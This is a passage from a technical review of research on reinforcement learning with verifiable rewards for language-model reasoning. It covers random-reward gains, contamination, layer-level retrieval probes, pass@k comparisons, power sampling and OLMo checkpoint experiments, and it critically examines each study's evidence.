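The test replaces competition mathematics with long calculations, and being good at one doesn't make a model good at the other. Most other explanations of the random-reward gain also predict that random rewards will fail here. If the gain on MATH-500 comes from writing more Python, for example, it should shrink on long expressions, where the model has to guess the output of a program it can't run. If the gain comes from overcoming the prompt template, its size here should depend on how much the template hurts arithmetic.

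The reward also changes. Under the graded reward, two wrong answers usually receive different rewards, so nearly every group of rollouts produces an update and the model can learn by getting closer to the correct answer. Reported performance is the same graded score, so part of the improvement may come from closer approximations rather than more exactly correct answers. The comparison shows that an informative reward beats a random one on this task, but it doesn't show how random rewards affected scores on MATH-500.

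Inverted rewards push the model away from correct answers whether or not it has seen the problems, so the collapse they cause is not evidence for or against contamination.

A cleaner test would use new competition problems while keeping the original training data and reward. Without one, nobody can say how much of the 21.4-point gain on MATH-500 is due to leaked problems. Random rewards can produce gains without leaks, since later experiments with OLMo also showed such gains on newly generated problems.

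*Reasoning or Memorization?* also measures the overlap between a model's answers before and after training, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on both lengths of RandomCalculation. The paper interprets the higher overlap on MATH-500 as a sign of recall. But the models in the RandomCalculation runs were trained on the kind of problem they were tested on, so one would expect their answers to change more. Long strings of digits also leave less room for overlap than ordinary mathematical prose.

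### Looking for retrieval inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B for evidence that the model retrieves stored answers. The model has 28 layers that process text one after another. Each layer contains an attention component, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which many researchers think stores much of what a model remembers.

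The first evidence comes from perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. During training on incorrect labels, the model's perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but rose on the full text of problems and answers. This fits a model that is learning to go straight from a familiar question to a stored answer while its general grasp of language gets worse. On Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

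To find the layers responsible, the researchers copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this recovered. Copying MLP activity recovered more than copying attention activity. Recovery was high through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. From this and several other measurements, they conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of an answer and that later layers, beginning with 21 and 22, adapt to that signal.

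They then tested the idea by replacing the MLP weights of selected layers in the trained model with the untrained ones. In a second test, they kept the trained weights only in the selected layers. The table gives accuracy on "leaked" problems, which the model answered incorrectly before training and correctly after it.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 (%) | Minerva Math (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78 | 50 |
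| Trained | 98 | 88 |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 reset | 86 | 72 |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 reset | 92 | 78 |
| Only layers 18–20 trained | n/a | 42 |
| Only layers 21–22 trained | 80 | 32 |
| Only layers 18–22 trained | n/a | 46 |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 on Minerva Math. These layers matter for the gain, but they can't produce it alone, because on Minerva Math the model with only layers 18 to 22 trained scored slightly lower than the untrained one.

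It's much less clear that the layers retrieve stored answers. The "leaked" label doesn't require evidence of a leak, since a problem also qualifies if the model learned to solve it, switched to a better method or started putting its answer in a box. In this test, the untrained model solves 78 percent of the "leaked" MATH-500 problems, all of which it had by definition got wrong before. The label must depend heavily on how or when someone runs the model.

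The Minerva Math results are even harder to reconcile with retrieval. The study treats this test as contaminated, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4 percent of its problems when given the first 60 percent of each. If layers 18 to 20 specialise in recalling leaked answers, resetting them shouldn't reduce accuracy more on a test the model can hardly recite than on one it can.

Another intervention strengthened or weakened a few individual neurons. At layer 18, weakening the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. However, the selection rule favoured neurons that promote the tokens of the correct answer. Strengthening such neurons could raise accuracy even on a problem the model had never seen, so the result doesn't show that the answer came from memory.

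In the most useful test, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the activity at layer 19 to recognise "leaked" problems, and weakened 50 neurons only when the classifier's score was high enough. The score reached that threshold on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right, and the model then failed 19 of the 128. No problem in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench reached the threshold, and accuracy there stayed the same.

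Those 19 problems are 15 percent of the newly solved ones, or 3.8 points on MATH-500. Retrieval might account for more than this, since weakening a few neurons may not block it completely, or for less, since the intervention could disrupt ordinary reasoning on problems that merely look like those in MATH-500. Some of the study's measurements come from incorrect-label training, whose reward contains some information, so the share under random rewards could be different.

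Qwen3-8B, a newer model, shows the pattern only partly. It resembled Qwen2.5-Math-7B in some measurements, but when the researchers copied activity between its trained and untrained versions, the results looked like those for Llama and OLMo.

### Gains where the model was already competent

*Mirage or Method?* proposes that random rewards and training on a single problem work when the base model is already good at a task, whether or not the task's test problems have leaked. It calls this competence *model-task alignment* and measures it by pass@k. The experiments cover Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and several sets of logic problems. They use DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit.

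The important cases are the Operation and Counterfactual parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test. Both models do well on them by pass@k, but neither Qwen2.5-7B nor the base version of the Llama model could exactly complete any of the problems when given the beginning. The comparison is SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that are very hard for both models. For all three tests, the training runs used easy SynLogic puzzles.

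| Model and test | Before (%) | Ground truth (%) | Random (%) | Incorrect label (%) | Format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Counterfactual | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 12.8 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, Counterfactual | 86.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 83.2 | 85.6 |
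| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The Operation results are good evidence that random rewards can raise scores without contamination. They also show that Python isn't always the reason scores rise, because the Llama model wrote no code on Operation before or after training with random rewards.

But competence does not fully predict the other results. On Counterfactual, the Llama model gained almost nothing from any reward, perhaps because it had little room to improve, and incorrect labels made both models worse. Qwen gained 8.7 points from random rewards on SynLogic, where the theory predicts little or no gain. The definition of competence is also not straightforward. *Mirage or Method?* classes BBH, a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks, as a weak match for Qwen and Operation as a strong one, although Qwen scores 45.2 percent on BBH and only 27.2 percent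 on Operation. Random rewards lowered Qwen's BBH score by 12.5 points.

Low baselines affect these experiments too. They report a starting MATH-500 score of 40.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6 percent before this training. Random rewards raised the model's score to 57.5 percent, which is below the baseline Hochlehnert and colleagues measured. On Operation, the Llama model gained 8 to 10 points from each of the random, incorrect-label and format rewards. These similar gains from different rewards suggest a common cause, and better-formatted answers are an obvious candidate. Nobody has tested this by trying a range of prompts on Operation.

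The evidence on single training problems fits the theory better, with one qualification. Training Qwen2.5-7B on one selected problem gave 65.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 71.0 percent for the full training set. On SynLogic, training on one selected puzzle gave 0.8 percent, compared with 42.6 percent for the full set. But the model never solved that puzzle during training, so the reward produced no update. When the researchers chose puzzles that the models could sometimes solve, accuracy rose on puzzles of the same type but not on other types.

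How well a model already handles a task also affects which rewards it needs. In one pair of experiments, Qwen2.5-7B learned only from its correct rollouts or only from its wrong ones. On MATH-500, it reached 70.3 percent with correct rollouts and 68.7 percent with wrong ones, both close to the result of ordinary training. On SynLogic, learning from correct rollouts gave 24.8 percent, while learning from wrong ones left it at 1.5 percent. A model that usually knows a good method can apparently improve just by learning to avoid its mistakes. On an unfamiliar task, there are too many ways to be wrong for this to work, so the model needs the reward to identify its rare successes.

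## Comparisons over many samples: new solutions or more frequent old ones

RLVR-trained models get more problems right on the first attempt than their base models do, which could mean that they have learned new solutions or that they produce existing ones more often. To test this, Yue and colleagues gave both kinds of model up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The base models caught up with the trained models and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

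### Where the curves cross

Most of the trained models came from other groups. The mathematics models included Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, all trained with GRPO on MATH and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Yue and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same sampling settings. They sampled 128 answers per problem on MATH-500, GSM8K and Minerva Math, and 1,024 on AMC and AIME 2024.

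On Minerva Math, the 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for strong AIME results, led their base models by nearly 30 points at small $k$ but fell behind them at large $k$.

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The coding results look similar. Coder-R1, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with RLVR on 12,000 programming problems, solved 20 of the roughly 50 problems in a published list from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. The model it started from solved 23, including four that Coder-R1 did not solve, but missed one that Coder-R1 solved.

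Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using six reinforcement learning algorithms on the same 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested the resulting models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 (%) | Omni-MATH pass@256 (%) | MATH-500 pass@1 (%) | MATH-500 pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
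| GRPO, step 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, step 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |

These results are less favorable to the base model than the paper's claim that base models consistently score higher at large $k$. On MATH-500, all six algorithms scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts, and GRPO fell below it only with longer training. On Omni-MATH, three of the six matched the base model. At this stage of training, RLVR had more than doubled pass@1 on Omni-MATH but barely changed pass@256.

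Pass@256 on the test problems fell later in training, by 4.4 points between steps 150 and 450, and part of this drop may be ordinary overfitting. Over the same steps, GRPO's pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the test problems. With 128 problems in each batch, training had gone through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times by step 450.

The choice of algorithm mattered little. Yue and colleagues subtract each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256 and call the difference the *sampling efficiency gap*. On Omni-MATH, the gaps calculated from the paper's table run from 41.0 points for RLOO to 45.3 for ReMax, though the range in the text is narrower, 42.6 to 43.9. They take these large gaps as a sign that current algorithms use only a small part of what the base model can do.

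One possible cause of the narrower coverage is that trained models have lower policy entropy, so their attempts resemble one another more. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's increased coverage, but the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@128 slightly. A small drift penalty lowered it, which is odd because the penalty is meant to keep the model close to the base model, which has wider coverage.

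Pass@k can show when a model has gained new ability. DeepSeek trained a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by its much stronger R1 model, and this version scored well above the base model at every k tested. Yue and colleagues contrast this with RLVR, where the model trains only on its own attempts.

Their evidence that the trained model's solutions already existed in the base model is more limited. They found that the base model predicted the trained model's answers about as well as the more likely of its own answers, but they tested this on only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model.

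### Lucky guesses and correct reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer without a valid solution. A program that guessed whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would get the answer to a given AIME problem at least once in 1,024 tries with probability $1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 0.64$, so it would "solve" about 19 of the 30 problems.

Yue and colleagues therefore asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer the AIME problems without any reasoning and removed those it got right more than 0 but less than 5 percent of the time. The curves for the remaining 18 problems looked much the same. They then read each model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5 percent. On AIME, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for five of six problems (they left out a seventh as ambiguous), and the trained model for four of six. On GSM8K, the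 base model had one for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25.

This suggests that most of the base model's rare successes are real, but the AIME sample is tiny and the standard for "correct" seems lenient. One of the two base-model chains that the paper prints as correct is for a problem about 900 residents who own various items. At the decisive step, the model uses 1,924 for a total that should be 2,024, and 805 for one that should be 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. The method is sound, but a strict marker would not accept the solution.

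Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter form of pass@k that counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. They conclude in their title that RLVR "implicitly incentivizes correct reasoning in base LLMs". The stricter score can be much lower than the ordinary one at large $k$. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's attempts end in the right answer, but only one in fifty of those has valid reasoning. The ordinary pass@1024 is then practically 1, while the stricter one is about 0.19.

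But if a language model grades the reasoning, its mistakes accumulate over many attempts, just as lucky guesses do. A judge that wrongly accepts 1 percent of faulty solutions will almost always accept at least one in a set of 1,024.

Programming avoids most of this problem, because a program that passes every unit test is very unlikely to be a guess. The coding curves crossed as well, so guessing can't be the only reason base models catch up.

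### What sharpening does with the reward

Suppose that Yue and colleagues are right and RLVR only sharpens. A simple calculation shows how much the reward can still contribute.

Consider training that maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the base model. As Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, explain, the best possible model under this objective gives an answer $y$ a probability proportional to

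$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the answer's reward. With the ground-truth reward, every correct answer's weight grows by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, and wrong answers keep theirs. A base model that solves a problem with probability $p$ becomes one that solves it with probability

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the factor is about 55 and pass@1 rises from 0.10 to 0.86. The base model's pass@64 was already $1 - 0.9^{64} \approx 0.999$, so the two models would barely differ at 64 attempts. If $p = 0$, the success rate stays at zero regardless of the factor.

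If the checker is instead noisy, with informativeness $J$, the expected reward of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $J$, so the odds are now multiplied by $e^{J/\beta}$.

| Reward | $J$ | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 1 | 0.86 |
| Noisy checker | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0.10 |
| Inverted checker | −1 | 0.002 |

All four rows start from the same base model, with the same pass@64, but whether pass@1 rises, stays the same or collapses depends entirely on the information in the reward. A high pass@k in the base model therefore doesn't show that the reward had no effect. Yue and colleagues used correct rewards in all their runs, so their results can't show how much of the rise in pass@1 would have happened without correct rewards.

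The calculation also makes the loss of coverage harder to explain as pure sharpening. In this ideal version, a reward with positive $J$ never lowers the chance of solving any problem, so pass@k should never fall. In practice, many recipes drop the drift penalty, and correct solutions to hard problems are rarely sampled. If the model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, a group of eight rollouts has only a 1.6 percent chance of containing a correct one. The reward then almost never reinforces that solution, while updates from other problems keep changing the model.

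Sharpening can also look like a new ability. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has about a 10 percent chance of solving it at least once at $k = 1{,}024$. Increasing the success rate per attempt by the same factor of 55 raises that chance to 99.6 percent, and an experimenter would probably record the problem as one that only the trained model can solve.

Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, also warn against concluding from failure on all $K$ attempts that the success rate is zero. After 64 failures in a row, a success rate as high as 4.6 percent is still compatible with the result at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

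Their own experiment illustrates the value of knowing which answers are right. It uses ordinary fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, on answers that the model produced and a checker passed. On a test of logical reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 50.3 percent with one answer per question. Training it on 3,190 problems that it had answered correctly the first time raised this to 55.8 percent. Training it instead on 3,190 problems that it had failed at first but solved within eight further samples raised the score to 62.6 percent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained only 0.3 points from the same method, because extra samples recovered few of its failures.

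### Longer runs, larger models and unfamiliar puzzles

A model may need more than a few hundred training steps to find solutions that its base version almost never writes. *ProRL* (2025) tested much longer training. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* that *ProRL* found strategies the base model did not reach even with extensive sampling, mainly in areas where the base model started out weak.

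Pass@256 fell between steps 150 and 450 in Yue and colleagues' GRPO run, so more steps alone can't be the answer. But that run reused the same 2,000 problems, and a long run on varied tasks may behave differently. Even a real gain in *ProRL* could come from very strong sharpening, because extensive sampling can miss rare solutions.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and 32B on 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, program simulation and tables to produce Guru-7B and Guru-32B. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model overtook Guru-7B at $k = 64$, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but Guru-32B stayed ahead of its base model throughout the tested range.

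This result disagrees with Yue and colleagues, who found that DAPO-32B, a model of the same size, eventually fell behind its base model on the same test. The training data and sampling settings differed. Model size may help, but it evidently doesn't decide the outcome by itself.

The clearest expansion came on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out a full arrangement of people, houses and possessions from a list of clues. Both Guru models solved puzzles that their base models did not solve at any tested $k$. Guru-7B levelled off at around 32 attempts, while Guru-32B was still improving at the largest $k$ tested.

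Cheng and colleagues suggest that RLVR mostly brings out existing knowledge in areas that pretraining covered well and teaches new skills elsewhere. Their transfer experiments are consistent with this. When they trained on 3,000 problems from one area at a time, scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even if the problems came from a different area. Scores on logic, simulation and table problems improved substantially only with training on the same kind of problem. Three other 7B models, trained by RLVR on mathematics or science, scored 1 percent or less on Zebra puzzles, compared with 39.4 percent for Guru-7B.

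This is good evidence that training on the right problems mattered for these puzzles, but weaker evidence of new reasoning. The grader extracts Zebra answers from a prescribed format, so formatting may again explain some of the base models' failures. Poor transfer also doesn't show that the base model's success rate was zero.

Pass@k also depends on the sampling settings. In their standard evaluation, Cheng and colleagues let the model choose at each position only among the most likely tokens that together make up 70 percent of the probability, while Yue and colleagues used 95 percent. A strict cut-off can reduce a small chance of success to zero, and then more attempts won't help. When Cheng and colleagues loosened the cut-off or raised the temperature, their trained model's pass@k improved at large $k$. They recommend treating pass@k as an informative but incomplete measure of what a model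 can do.

### Agents that look things up

A model that uses tools can act on what it finds, which differs from making more independent attempts. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of this film?", it must first search for the director and then use the name in a second search. If each attempt allows only one search, drawing more samples may never produce the answer.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore count two budgets, the number of independent attempts ($k$) and the maximum number of search rounds in each attempt ($T$). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions, rewarding exact answers, then tested it on three sets of 100 problems. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. "Fine-tuned" is the same starting model trained instead on expert search records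 for those 200 questions.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Gained / lost with GRPO | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 sample, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 / 3 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 / 1 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 / 1 | 73 |

On the dependent searches, the untrained model scored 36.3 percent with one attempt, against 33.5 for the trained model. The trained model caught up at about four attempts and led by 4 points with 64. This is the reverse of Yue and colleagues' pattern, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent can do.

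The result is too small to support that conclusion. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split of at least five to one in either direction would happen about 22 percent of the time. On the mathematics problems, which the training did not include, three problems were gained and three were lost, by chance or as a side effect. The evidence for a difference between GRPO and fine-tuning is stronger. On dependent searches, GRPO solved nine questions that fine-tuning did not, while the reverse was true of only one.

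Greater variety could also explain the widening gap. The trained agent produced an average of 45.5 different search sequences per question, compared with 40.1 for the untrained one. If two agents have the same average success rate, the one whose successes are spread over more questions will do better at large $k$. Zhai and colleagues say that training reweighted strategies the base model already had, and they found that neither agent benefited from more than two rounds of search. They also claim that the base model could not have solved the questions gained through training with any number of attempts, but 64 attempts cannot establish that.

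### Sampling better from the base model without a reward

If RLVR only raises the probability of good answers that the base model was already likely to give, a better way of sampling from that model might have the same effect without training or a checker. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this by raising the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power $\alpha$, usually 4, and sampling in proportion to the result. This *power distribution* favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability.

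Power sampling applies the power $\alpha$ to the probability of a complete answer, whereas lowering the temperature applies it to one token at a time. Suppose a model begins a solution in one way with probability 0.4 and always finishes it identically. It begins in another way with probability 0.6 and then chooses evenly among three endings, so each of those complete answers has probability 0.2. With $\alpha = 4$, low-temperature sampling takes the second beginning 84 percent of the time, because it weights the two beginnings by $0.6^4$ and $0.4^4$. Power sampling takes the first beginning 84 percent of the time, because it weights the complete answers, giving $0.4^4$ to the first and $0.2^4$ to each of the other three.

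Nobody can calculate these weights for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version depending on how likely each version is under the base model. It repeats the rewriting step ten times per block. On MATH-500, this method uses nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

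For comparison, they trained the same models with GRPO on MATH, using Shao and colleagues' implementation. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Model and test | Standard sampling (%) | Low temperature (%) | Power sampling (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
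| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered about 87 percent of GRPO's gain for both Qwen models. It also kept the variety that GRPO lost. With several attempts per problem, it beat GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and with many attempts it matched the base model. The comparison with GRPO on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO hardly improved that model in the subject it trained on and made its programming worse.

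Much of the gain did not require a special sampler. Lowering the temperature brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 69.0 percent, two thirds of the way to GRPO's score and close to the 70.8 percent that Shao and colleagues reached with random rewards. Random-reward training that lowers entropy might work in a similar way to lowering the temperature. The similarity is limited, though, because Chen and colleagues saw accuracy rise while entropy also rose. A low temperature also doesn't make up for an unsuitable prompt, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* found with Qwen's chat template.

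*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaced the repeated rewriting with a method that is over ten times faster, and argues that the abilities credited to reinforcement learning are largely latent in the base model. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) connects the method to the sharpening formula. If the reward in that formula is the base model's own log-probability for the answer, the result is

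$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

which is the power distribution with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$. Power sampling therefore has a reward after all, but one that rates how likely an answer is instead of whether it's correct. It should work where the two go together.

### Where sampling without a reward falls short

Mittal and colleagues compared a correctness reward with a reward based on the base model's log-probability, using the same training method and data. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 58.3 percent before training and 66.9 percent after training with the correctness reward. With the log-probability reward, its accuracy peaked at 63.5 percent and then fell to 19.6 percent.

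The reward kept rising during collapses of this kind, so the optimisation was working but its goal was wrong. Every extra token lowers the probability of a complete answer, so the most likely answers are often very short. When Mittal and colleagues made the model write to a fixed length during training, the final score was 60.0 percent instead of 19.6 percent. The run without a fixed length collapsed even though the scoring model was frozen throughout, which kept the target fixed.

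Sampling methods that leave the model unchanged did much better on these easier tests. Power sampling reached 65.8 percent on MATH-500. Beam search, which keeps the few most likely partial answers as it writes, reached 69.2 percent and beat training with the correctness reward. Mittal and colleagues suspect that such methods help because they use too little computing power to reach the bad optimum.

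Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained models to match the power distribution more closely than the samplers do, but the gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. They think the samplers work because they pick out likely answers, not because they reproduce the power distribution. Training was more successful in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026). Choosing among sixteen candidates raised the untrained model's score by 12.4 points, and training on the power distribution raised it by 11.6 points with a single answer.

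The difference between the two rewards is clearer on harder problems. Mittal and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. Power sampling and beam search did worse than ordinary sampling. Training with the correctness reward did best and also improved pass@k.

Their power-sampling figures call for some caution. With $\alpha = 1$, the power distribution is the base model's own, so the sampler should score the same as ordinary sampling. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it scored 47.7 percent, while ordinary sampling scored 58.3. Either the settings differed or the sampler has a fault, and in both cases its poor AIME results may partly reflect the implementation.

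*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) supports the main finding with a separate test that used Karan and Du's settings. On three base models, power sampling improved MATH-500 scores by only 2.4 to 3.5 points over sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already provides some of the benefit of a low temperature. On AIME 2025, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 9.6 to 13.8 percent, but always picking the most likely token gave 13.3 percent. Across two models and two AIME tests, reinforcement learning scored about 5 to 14 points higher than power sampling.

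The formulas suggest why the gap should appear on hard problems. If a correct solution is half as likely as a wrong one, power sampling with $\alpha = 4$ makes it one sixteenth as likely as the wrong one. A perfect checker with $\beta = 0.25$ multiplies the odds of the correct solution by about 55, whatever those odds were before.

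## Experiments that control what the model learned before

Outsiders can't inspect the pretraining data of Qwen or Llama, so it is hard to tell what those models had learned before RLVR. To avoid this problem, some researchers run RLVR on checkpoints from different points in an open model's pretraining. Others plant an answer in a model before RLVR, or train small models from scratch on problems they generated.

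### Correct and random rewards at different stages of pretraining

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues started the same training from 37 checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo2-7B. Twenty-five come from ordinary pretraining, which uses mostly web text and ends at 3,896 billion tokens. Twelve come from *mid-training*, a shorter stage on selected material that, for this model, includes worked school arithmetic.

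The model was trained on arithmetic word problems that a program generated from templates, with 200 held out for testing. It had probably seen many similar problems before, but it is very unlikely to have memorized the answers to these. At each of 500 training steps, it generated four rollouts for one problem. The reward depended either on whether the answer was correct (four runs per checkpoint) or on a fair coin toss (eight runs). Training changed only a small set of added weights.

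The table shows a selection of checkpoints, with averages calculated from the paper's scores for individual runs.

| Checkpoint (tokens) | Accuracy before (%) | Average after correct rewards (%) | Average after random rewards (%) | Range of random-reward runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 34 billion | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0–2.0 |
| Pretraining, 462 billion | 3.5 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 0–4.5 |
| Pretraining, 839 billion | 3.5 | 31.1 | 3.0 | 1.5–4.0 |
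| End of pretraining | 2.5 | 82.0 | 6.8 | 2.0–13.0 |
| Mid-training, 5 billion | 13.5 | 99.4 | 40.3 | 2.5–77.5 |
| Mid-training, 13 billion | 19.0 | 99.4 | 7.3 | 0–20.0 |
| Mid-training, 21 billion | 26.0 | 99.5 | 39.3 | 3.0–89.5 |
| Mid-training, 50 billion | 20.5 | 99.4 | 13.8 | 0–23.5 |

Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards had any effect. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random ones 4.3. Five billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points on average. That gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent, while the other four ended between 2.5 and 17.5 percent. Mao and colleagues call the three stages *dormant*, *receptive* and *autodidactic* (self-taught).

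"Autodidactic" describes that one checkpoint better than mid-training as a whole. The average gain from random rewards at each of the twelve mid-training checkpoints ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three checkpoints averaged more than 10. The average over all twelve is about 3.7 points, slightly less than at the end of pretraining. But the results became more spread out. Fifteen of the 96 random-reward runs in mid-training ended at 50 percent or higher, compared with none of the 200 in pretraining. Another 20 reached 50 percent but had fallen back below it by step 500.

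The main figures hide much of this instability because they plot only the best run at each checkpoint, out of eight with random rewards and four with correct rewards. At 38 billion tokens into mid-training, the best random-reward run ended at 82.0 percent, while the average was 22.5, hardly above the starting accuracy of 21.0.

Even at the most favourable checkpoint, random rewards produced on average only 31 percent of the gain from correct ones, and at the end of pretraining only 5 percent. The headline figure for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 was 74 percent. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the random-reward runs also had a small extra term in the loss.)

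Starting accuracy was a poor predictor of how much reinforcement learning would improve the model. The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both solved 3.5 percent of the test problems, but training with correct rewards raised the earlier one to 5.3 percent and the later one to 31.1 percent. The training between the two checkpoints had made the model better able to benefit from reinforcement learning without raising its starting accuracy.

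How the scoring program reads an answer also affects these results. If it finds no marked answer, it uses the last number in the response. Before further training, checkpoints often answer the question, then invent another and start answering that, so the program reads the wrong number. When Mao and colleagues scored only the text before the invented question, the end-of-pretraining checkpoint's score rose from 2.5 to 41.5 percent. From that baseline, the final average of 82.0 percent would be a gain of about 40 points, half the reported gain. The first mid-training checkpoint's score rose only from 13.5 to 14.5 percent.

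A stricter scorer accepts an answer only if it is on the separate line that the prompt asks for. With this scorer, all 15 high-scoring random-reward runs fall below 50 percent, and 11 score zero. So these runs did not improve by learning the requested layout, although some may have learned to stop after one answer.

The order of the stages was similar on other tasks, but the timing differed. One task gave the model a list of facts about invented people and asked where they live. At 462 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy from 3 to about 97 percent, while random rewards reached at most 26 percent, about what guessing among the four cities would give. On short programming problems, every correct-reward run in mid-training reached at least 16.5 percent, while most random-reward runs stayed near zero. OLMo-3-7B, a newer model, gained 17.7 points on average from random rewards at its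 last mid-training checkpoint, but SmolLM2-1.7B never gained much from random rewards.

### What the theorem on random rewards proves

Mao and colleagues also prove that a coin-toss reward tells the model nothing about which answers are right. Let $R$ be the reward for a rollout, $C$ whether the rollout is correct, $X$ the problem and $H$ everything that happened earlier in training. If each reward is an independent coin toss, then

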